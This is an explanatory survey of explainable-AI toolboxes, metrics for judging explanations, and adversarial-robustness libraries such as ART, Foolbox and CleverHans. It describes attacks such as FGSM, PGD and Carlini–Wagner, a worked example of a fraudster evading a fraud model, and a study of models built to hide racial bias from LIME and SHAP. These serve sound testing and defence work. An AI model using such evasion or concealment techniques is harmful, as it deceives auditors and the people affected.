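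One Captum example uses an unfinished prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The prompt ends with "His personal interests include", and the continuation being explained is golf, hiking and cooking. Removing only the token "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist, and the model's response to nonsense is little evidence of how it responds to real text. Captum therefore lets the user treat "Palm Coast" as one feature and replace it with a sensible alternative, such as Seattle. Dave could likewise be replaced with Sarah, and "lawyer" with "doctor". The replacement words the user chooses are the baseline.

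Using Shapley values, Miglani and colleagues found that "Palm Coast" had the largest effect on "golf". The effect was 1.08 on a logarithmic scale, which means it made "golf" nearly three times as likely. "Dave" and "His" made "golf" more likely and "cooking" less likely, an association that Miglani and colleagues describe as potentially biased.

Another test used a prompt that asked the model to judge a film review and included four worked examples. Compared with a prompt with no examples, all four lowered the model's confidence that a glowing review was positive. The one positive example lowered it the most, by 0.28. A developer can see from this that the examples weren't helping in this case, but not why.

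Some of these methods need only query access to a model, provided the service reports token probabilities, while others, including integrated gradients, need the model's weights. Ecco and inseq, two libraries for explaining language models, use Captum's methods. *Interpreto* (2025) introduced a separate library for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The other three toolboxes were initially less suited to explaining text generation. Alibi could explain text classifiers from the beginning, but its founding paper lists only classification and regression as tasks, and the toolbox has not had a new release in a long time. AIX360's methods required any text to be converted into numbers first. InterpretML's EBM needs features that are meaningful individually, and free-form conversation mostly lacks these, unlike a bank's application form.

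## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Explanation software always produces an answer, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one. Researchers therefore score explanations, mostly on four properties. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in, such as the number of features with a sizeable attribution. Usefulness is whether people do some task better with the explanation than without it.

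An explanation can have some of the properties of faithfulness, stability and simplicity while lacking others. If a program tells every loan applicant that only income mattered, its explanation is stable and simple, but it is false unless the model ignores everything else. A printout of all the weights in a neural network is completely faithful but too complex for anyone to use. A faithful explanation sometimes cannot be stable. For example, if a model refuses everyone under 21, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly on an applicant's 21st birthday.

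People also tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which is different from whether it is faithful to the model. *VitrAI* (Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues, 2021) cites a model that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks mistaken, but it is faithful, and it shows a developer that the model is bad. When Hanussek and colleagues tried LIME and SHAP on a model that recognises makes of car, LIME highlighted irrelevant background in four of seven photographs, and SHAP highlighted incomprehensible regions in all seven. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

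### The metrics in AIX360 and Captum

AIX360 has two metrics, and both test faithfulness by replacing features with a base value that the user chooses. For the faithfulness metric, the software replaces one feature $i$ at a time and records $p_i$, the probability that the model now gives to the class it originally predicted. Replacing an important feature should lower the probability a lot. The score is therefore the correlation between the attributions $\phi_i$ and these probabilities, with the sign reversed:

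$$F = -\,\text{corr}\bigl((\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d),\,(p_1,\dots,p_d)\bigr)$$

A score of 1 is the best possible. The monotonicity metric works in the other direction. The software starts from an input made up entirely of base values and restores the real values one by one, from the least important feature to the most important. If $x^{(m)}$ is the input after $m$ steps and $p$ is the probability of the original class, the explanation passes when

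$$p(x^{(1)}) \le p(x^{(2)}) \le \dots \le p(x^{(d)})$$

Captum has one metric for faithfulness and one for stability. Its infidelity metric subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the actual drop in the model's score $f$ with the drop that the attributions predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Its sensitivity metric looks for the largest change in the explanation within a small distance $r$ of the input, relative to the size of the original explanation:

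$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert}$$

Low values are better for both. Captum estimates the maximum from ten random points by default, so it can easily miss the worst case.

In Captum's toy network, the second score has a gradient of (3, 6, 9) at the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and integrated gradients of (1.5, 1.2, 7.2) from a baseline of zeros. Setting only the first, second or third input value to zero lowers the score from 10.9 to 9.4, 9.7 or 4.2, respectively. The table applies AIX360's formula to scores instead of probabilities because the probabilities stay close to 1.

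| Metric | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AIX360 faithfulness, base value 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| AIX360 faithfulness, base value 1 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Captum infidelity, third input lowered by 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Captum sensitivity, inputs moved by up to 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |

AIX360's faithfulness metric and Captum's infidelity both measure faithfulness, but integrated gradients do better on the first and the plain gradient does better on the second. This is because AIX360's metric tests how well an explanation divides the total change in output from the baseline among the inputs, as integrated gradients do, while infidelity tests how well it predicts the effect of a small change, as the gradient does. Captum lets users rescale the input changes to suit integrated gradients, and their infidelity in this example is then also zero. The base value matters just as much, since replacing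 inputs with ones instead of zeros halves the faithfulness score of integrated gradients and reduces the gradient's to zero.

Monotonicity can't distinguish between the two explanations, because this network's score rises at every step regardless of the order in which the software restores the inputs. Even an explanation that ranked the inputs backwards would pass the test.

### Quantus and the missing right answer

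*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduced a separate toolbox that has the largest collection of such metrics. It started with more than 30, which fall into six groups.

| Group | What the metrics check |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the features ranked highest changes the output most |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation survives small changes to the input |
| Localisation | Whether the highlighted pixels lie inside the object |
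| Complexity | Whether a few features account for most of the attribution |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model or its training labels |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation satisfies properties such as completeness |

"Robustness" here means the stability of the explanation, not the model's resistance to attack. One common measure of complexity is the entropy of the attributions:

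$$C = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The score is zero when one feature gets all the credit and highest when all features share it equally. In the toy network, integrated gradients score 0.77 and the gradient scores 1.01. The maximum is 1.10.

An explanation can score well on one group of metrics and poorly on another. The explanation that highlighted the snow behind the husky was faithful because the model had relied on the snow. For that same reason it would fail a localisation test, which measures whether the highlighted area falls on the animal.

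All these metrics are substitutes for comparing an explanation with a known correct one. Quantus' *Getting Started* acknowledges that there is no ground truth for what an explanation should look like. Researchers can build artificial models whose true feature importances they know, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that these importances are usually unknown for the models people need to explain.

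Evaluators usually test an explanation by deleting the features it marks as important and measuring how much the model's output changes. However, the output may change only because the altered input is unlike any the model saw in training. Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by deleting those features throughout the training data and training a new model on what remains. Krishna and colleagues object that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Even with access, they would learn about the retrained model rather than the one in use.

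How the software fills the gap can also change which method ranks highest. Quantus's project page gives pixel replacement as an example of a single setting that affects how explanation methods rank. Researchers are still studying how to identify reliable metrics (*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, 2023) and how baselines affect them (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025). *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, describes the variety of evaluation practices as a significant barrier to standard metrics. For now, a faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the metric and the replacement values.

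### A biased model that looks fair

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of inputs, which often look different from real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this difference to attack both methods. They built models that decided real cases by race or sex alone, but used a harmless feature when the input looked artificial.

Slack and colleagues tested the models on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91 percent of the loan applicants. SHAP ranked it first for 84 percent of the defendants, all the communities and 85 percent of the applicants. When the models used two harmless features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67 percent for the defendants and 71 percent for the communities. They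 attribute SHAP's better results to local accuracy, the requirement that the attributions add up to the model's prediction, which tends to distribute attribution across several features.

The models built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions on real test cases as the openly biased models, but those built to deceive SHAP matched the biased models on only 75 to 91 percent of those cases. Changing LIME's width setting or the number of comparison points for SHAP didn't expose the bias.

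Slack and colleagues imagine a company that must give customers and regulators query access to its model before using it. A regulator who relied on LIME or SHAP could approve a model that decides by race. But comparing real decisions across racial groups would have exposed the models in the experiment, because they used only race. The experiment is strong evidence against using LIME or SHAP as the only check for discrimination, but weaker evidence about how the methods perform when developers are honest. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

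### Explanations that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test explanations without knowing the correct one. Scrambling a model's weights should change an explanation of what the model computes. The paper applied this test to saliency maps, which are images showing how much of a model's output is attributed to each pixel.

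"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The test replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting near the output and working back to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the original. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the picture. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and guided backpropagation together. Captum offers both of the methods that failed the test.

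"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test on networks trained with shuffled image labels, which left nothing to learn except the arbitrary labels. The networks were trained until they matched more than 95 percent of these labels, and their maps were then compared with those from properly trained networks. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The method's maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

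Judging integrated gradients maps by eye is risky. In the randomised Inception network, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages, even though the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, with their signs included, fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through regardless of what the network has learned.

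*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the methods that failed had scored well on other metrics, so a good score on those metrics doesn't guarantee that an explanation depends on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradient calculation responded to the scrambled weights.

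*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation. It tested models on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted the correct object and looked clearly different from those of a network with random weights, so guided backpropagation passed. The outcome of the test evidently depends on the images, and failing it on ordinary photographs may not rule out a method for every use. Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues called their work a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

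### When two methods disagree

A developer who distrusts one method can try another, and in interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always did. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six metrics, of which the simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

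$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that occupy the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign in both. In the toy network, the top two inputs are the third and the second for the gradient, and the third and the first for integrated gradients. The two methods share one of their top two inputs, so feature agreement is one half.

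The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that their rankings tended to run in opposite directions. The data had only seven features, so the software could calculate the Shapley values exactly, and sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when the features were whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90). When the features were pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had almost no correlation (0.001).

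Some of this disagreement is probably harmless. On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. As the toy network shows, the first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, while the second measures how much each input contributed to the output. Both pairs can therefore be correct even when they disagree.

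Practitioners don't seem to have a good way to choose between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide to faithfulness, as the husky example shows. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested a metric. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, but this is 12 of those 14 people.

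### What data scientists make of the charts

People can misread even a perfectly faithful explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used InterpretML's generalised additive models (GAMs), the family of glass-box models that includes the Explainable Boosting Machine.

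The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with the spike, and the group found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

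Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the features so that the least important ones appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. Only 18 percent of all participants rated the model's readiness as low. Just 5.6 percent could accurately say what the score on a single-case chart represented, and 1.9 percent could do so for each of the other charts.

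GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. The comparison needs some caution because three of the researchers had also written the paper that introduced InterpretML, and the two groups saw different underlying models. It still shows that faithfulness isn't enough, since people misread a GAM's charts even though they represent the model exactly.

In a study of 46 people, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*) found that participants understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well when a case lay near the model's decision boundary. Borderline cases are also the ones people are likely to dispute. In a trial run, participants had read their own assumptions about features such as "crime rate" into the charts, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5, whereas a loan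 officer would see the real names.

### Testing an explanation against a task

Defenders of these methods reply that nobody should expect one explanation to answer every question about a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as "signals to be used alongside other debugging, validation, and verification approaches". It proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more closely, although agreement doesn't make the explanations true. A better defence is to measure whether an explanation helps with a specific task.

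Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so it was unclear how much the charts had helped. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) recreated the missing-value bug from that study and recruited 80 online workers, 20 for each condition. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and then had to say, for 15 more, whether the data contained the bug. Another 80 workers had to predict whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased.

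| What participants saw | Spotted the bug correctly | Predicted the effect of an increase correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 64.4% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 69.4% |
| No explanation | 40.7% | 48.6% |

SHAP and GAMs clearly helped people find the bug, and LIME did not. On the other task, LIME helped, while people with SHAP or a GAM did no better than chance. SHAP values compare an applicant with a baseline, so a positive value for income doesn't mean that a higher income would raise the applicant's score further. With groups of 20, the margins of error were up to 12 percentage points either way, but the gaps between LIME and the other methods were statistically significant on both tasks.

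These results partly support the defenders. People without a data-science background could use explanations to find a real fault, but about a third of their answers were still wrong. They had also practised on examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault does not have.

Before recruiting anyone, Chen and colleagues trained a separate machine-learning model, a simulated user, to do each task from the same information, so they could screen out explanations that don't contain the answer. For the missing-value bug, the simulated user was right 63 percent of the time with the SHAP explanation of one case, 84 percent with ten and 99.8 percent with a hundred. The human participants saw a thousand cases plotted on one chart. A rejected applicant would receive the explanation of a single decision, which contains very little evidence of this kind of fault.

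## Adversarial robustness: what ART, Foolbox and CleverHans measure

Attack software, like counterfactual methods, searches for small changes to an input. The result is an adversarial example, which the model gets wrong even though a person would overlook the change. According to *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that almost invisible changes were enough to cause errors in the neural networks of the day. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) adds that the change can be so small that it is lost when the picture is saved with the usual 256 brightness levels.

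ART, Foolbox and CleverHans produce such inputs so that developers can measure how well their own models resist them, a property called adversarial robustness. It also interests people who don't expect an attacker, because a model that no attacker can fool within some region of inputs will also withstand any accidental change within that region. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which is concerned with noise and faulty sensors, defines robustness for aircraft software as the ability to give the same output while the input varies within some region.

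### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A robustness figure can't be interpreted without a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. The attacker may have white-box or black-box access to the model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also describes the transfer attack, which needs no queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and tries them on the real one. This can work even when the two models have very different designs, as long as they do the same task.

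An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. A model can therefore look much more robust if the tester counts only targeted attacks.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker may change an input $x$. If the attack turns $x$ into $x + \delta$, the tester requires $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$, where the norm measures the size of $\delta$.

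| Norm | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, the maximum norm | The largest change to any one feature | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ |
| $\ell_2$, the Euclidean norm | The straight-line distance between the two inputs | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | The total of all the changes | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ |
| $\ell_0$ | The number of features changed | Count of $\delta_i \neq 0$ |

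For photographs, testers often use a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Norms only roughly approximate what people notice or what an attacker can do. Slightly brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel without misleading anyone. An attacker can also put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than this budget allows.

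### One model, two robustness figures

Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraud when $2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ exceeds 0.5, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. A fraudulent payment with features (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above the threshold. The fraudster wants to lower the score by at least 0.3 so that the model doesn't flag the payment.

If he may move each feature by up to $\epsilon$, he should lower the first and third features and raise the second, all by the full amount. The score falls by $2\epsilon + \epsilon + \epsilon = 4\epsilon$, so the payment reaches the threshold when $\epsilon = 0.3/4 = 0.075$. If the limit is on Euclidean distance instead, he should change each feature in proportion to its weight. The payment then reaches the threshold with the change (−0.1, +0.05, −0.05), which has length 0.122. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, he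 should change only the first feature, lowering it by 0.15.

The same formula covers all three cases:

$$\text{smallest change} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\lVert w \rVert_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, here (2, −1, 1), and $p$ is the norm of the budget. For the maximum norm $q$ is 1, for the Euclidean norm it is 2, and for $\ell_1$ it is infinity.

The model's robustness on this payment is therefore 0.075 or 0.122, and both figures are exact. It would be easy to shrug this off as a matter of units, like miles and kilometres, but the choice of norm can also change which of two models looks better. Compare a second model that uses only the first feature, with a weight of 3 and the same margin:

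| Weights | Smallest change, maximum norm | Smallest change, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1) | 0.075 | 0.122 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The second model is more robust in the maximum norm and less robust in the Euclidean norm. A bank that could pick the norm after seeing the results could report either model as more robust.

### How often an attack succeeds, and how small a change suffices

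*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack tries to maximize the model's error with a change to the input no larger than $\epsilon$, and the tester counts how often it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works, and the tester reports the mean or median size of these changes.

If $d_i$ is the smallest successful change that the software finds for test input $i$, counted as zero when the model is already wrong, then robust accuracy is the share of inputs with a $d_i$ above the budget:

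$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon]$$

Take ten test inputs whose smallest changes are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.12.

| Budget | Inputs the model gets wrong | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10% |

The average smallest change is 0.045. A report could accurately call this model 60 percent robust or 10 percent robust, depending on the budget $\epsilon$, so a percentage is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the budget. Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget as a curve. The area under the whole curve equals the average smallest change, so the results from the two families of attack summarise the same distances, provided that the attacks find the true minimum.

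Robust accuracy counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack. Without that condition, a useless model that always gives the same answer could get a perfect score. In Captum's toy network, for example, the first class never scores higher than the second, whatever the input, so no attack can change the network's answer to the first class.

### How the attacks search

Training lowers the loss, which for most classifiers is $L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

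The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), who introduced ART in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, give a version equivalent to

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so almost every feature moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The software then clips any value outside the valid range, such as a brightness below zero. In the fraud example, the signs are (−, +, −), and one step of just over 0.075 changes the decision. For a Euclidean budget, the software divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, which gives the proportional change of length 0.122.

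On a linear model, no attack can do better than FGSM. A neural network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of a long step. Suppose a network misreads a picture only when one pixel gets brighter by between 0.05 and 0.08. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.1 and misses that range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

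$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the input back within the budget if a step takes it outside. For the maximum norm, the projection trims each feature's change to at most $\epsilon$. For the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$. With steps of 0.02, PGD reaches 0.06 on its third step and succeeds, provided the software keeps that result. Papernot and colleagues explain that PGD also restarts from many random points within the budget, because a search from one starting point can get stuck where the loss is flat or has a minor peak.

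Minimum-norm attacks need a different approach. DeepFool pretends that the network is linear, calculates the distance to the nearest boundary between classes, moves there and repeats the calculation until the class changes. On the fraud model, its first step is already the exact answer. The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the problem as a trade-off, much like the search for a counterfactual explanation:

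$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(z_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is zero once some other class leads the correct one by at least $\kappa$. The tester chooses $\kappa$, and a larger value requires a more decisive error. The software tries several values of $c$ to find the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. Papernot and colleagues call the attack quite powerful but often much slower than the others.

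Decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class, start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original input while trying to keep it misclassified. Rauber and colleagues report that their own method of this kind, the Boundary Attack, finds changes as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks. Withholding the gradient therefore slows an attack but doesn't necessarily make the model more robust.

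### What an attack can prove

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness. If the software changes an input by 0.1 and the model gets it wrong, the smallest change that causes an error is at most 0.1, and anyone can check this by running the model once on the changed input. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded.

The bound can be loose even for a linear model. The ART founding paper extends the fast gradient method to the $\ell_1$ norm by dividing the gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm. In the fraud example, this attack needs a total change of 0.2, although changing the first feature by 0.15 is enough. A tester who relied on this attack would overstate the model's robustness by a third. ART 1.18.0 corrected how PGD scales gradients for norms other than the Euclidean and maximum norms, according to the release notes reproduced on NewReleases.

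Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each input. For robust accuracy, an input counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. One attack might leave 50 percent of inputs correctly classified and another 48 percent, but the two together might leave only 42 percent because they succeed on different inputs.

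Certified robustness methods try to prove that no change within the budget can alter the prediction, rather than search for one that does. An input may be safe even if the software can't find a proof, so the share of inputs it certifies as correct is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under such changes.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. The model still classifies 420 of them correctly after every attack tried, and the software proves that 300 of those are safe. The true robust accuracy on these inputs is then between 30 and 42 percent, because the other 120 have been neither successfully attacked nor proven safe. Stronger attacks or better proofs can only narrow this range. The range is valid only if both figures refer to the same model, inputs, norm and perturbation budget.

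The gap matters because researchers have often broken defences that had resisted every earlier attack. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives this as the reason for wanting guarantees.

### How a proof works

One way to certify a network is to follow a range of inputs through it instead of a single input. In the fraud example, if each feature can vary by up to 0.05, the first lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the second between 0.55 and 0.65, and the third between 0.35 and 0.45. The lowest possible score is $0.9 - 0.65 + 0.35 = 0.6$, which is still above 0.5, so no attack within this budget can keep the payment from being flagged.

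In a network, the software repeats this calculation layer by layer, and the ranges become wider than they need to be. If two middle units both equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the calculation treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can add up until the proof fails for inputs that are safe. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* found that, as of 2020, methods of this type had seen limited use on large photographs. ART includes interval certification, and one of its example notebooks reports a network's ordinary accuracy, then its certified robustness.

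Randomized smoothing copes better with large networks. It builds a new classifier $g$ around the original classifier $f$ by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most frequent answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k P\bigl(f(x + \eta) = k\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small deliberate change makes little difference to an input already buried in noise. If the most frequent class has a probability of at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

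$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.32.

The software can't calculate $p_A$ exactly, so it samples noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate. ART's documentation of randomized smoothing gives a default failure probability of 0.001 and default noise of 0.1. With those settings, the certified radius is at most 0.15 with 100 copies and 0.32 with 10,000, even if every copy gets the same answer. More noise extends the radius but hides detail the classifier needs, so accuracy tends to fall.

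Such a certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover the original one if the company deploys that instead. It is also statistical, so with the default setting, up to one in 1,000 certificates may be wrong on average.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 49 percent provable accuracy against changes of Euclidean length below 127/255. That is a real achievement for a network of this size, but the guarantee covers only small changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length moves each value by a third of a brightness step. The usual maximum-norm limit is eight steps per value. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still lists the gap between theory and practical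 performance as future work.

ART can also verify models made of decision trees, which many companies use for tabular data. Its CLEVER score looks like another certificate but isn't one. For a rival class $k$, it is

$$\gamma = \min\left(\frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\hat{s}},\; r\right)$$

where $y$ is the predicted class, $\hat{s}$ is the steepest slope of the difference between the two scores, and $r$ is the largest distance the software considers. On the fraud model, the slope is the same everywhere and the score gives the exact answer. For a neural network, the software estimates the slope from random points. If it misses the steepest place, the score will be too high and a smaller change may succeed. Nicolae and colleagues accordingly describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound.

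### What each library is for

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read its questioner's body language. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares the horse to models that often get the right answer for the wrong reason. The library supplies reference versions of published attacks. Papernot and colleagues argue that robustness results are not comparable without these, because high accuracy under attack may reflect either a robust model or a badly programmed attack.

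The CleverHans paper claims that researchers who use the library can be assured that high accuracy corresponds to a robust model. This is too strong, as the paper's sample report shows. It lists a model that scores 97.9 percent after FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Even if the code is flawless, that figure shows only that the model withstands a single-step attack, and an iterative attack such as PGD might reduce its accuracy to almost nothing. The library is valuable because it makes two such results comparable.

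Foolbox is based on the idea that the best measure of robustness is the smallest change to an input that makes an attack succeed. Its founding paper defines robustness as the average size of that change over many inputs. Most Foolbox attacks tune their own settings to look for the smallest change. The Foolbox version of FGSM, for instance, tries different step sizes instead of requiring the user to set $\epsilon$. The user chooses what counts as success. Under top-k misclassification, for example, an attack succeeds only if the correct class is no longer among the model's top k predictions, which suits a photo-search service that shows several results.

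ART has the widest range. Version 1.0 offered 17 evasion attacks, and the current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists more than 40, including attacks on speech recognition and on software that locates objects in pictures. It has its own measure of the average change needed, called empirical robustness:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert_p}{\lVert x_i \rVert_p}$$

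The set $I$ contains only the inputs on which the attack succeeded, so the score can mislead. If an attack fails on 99 of 100 inputs and succeeds on the other with a tiny change, the score is tiny and the model looks fragile. The score should therefore always appear with the attack's success rate. ART also divides by the size of the input, so its score for the fraud example is 0.14, while the plain Euclidean distance is 0.122.

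| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Accuracy on attacked inputs | Smallest successful change | Either, plus tests of other threats |
| Proofs of robustness | Not in the founding report | Not in the founding paper | Intervals, smoothing, decision trees |
| Comparable results need the same | Major version | Major and minor version | Major and minor version |

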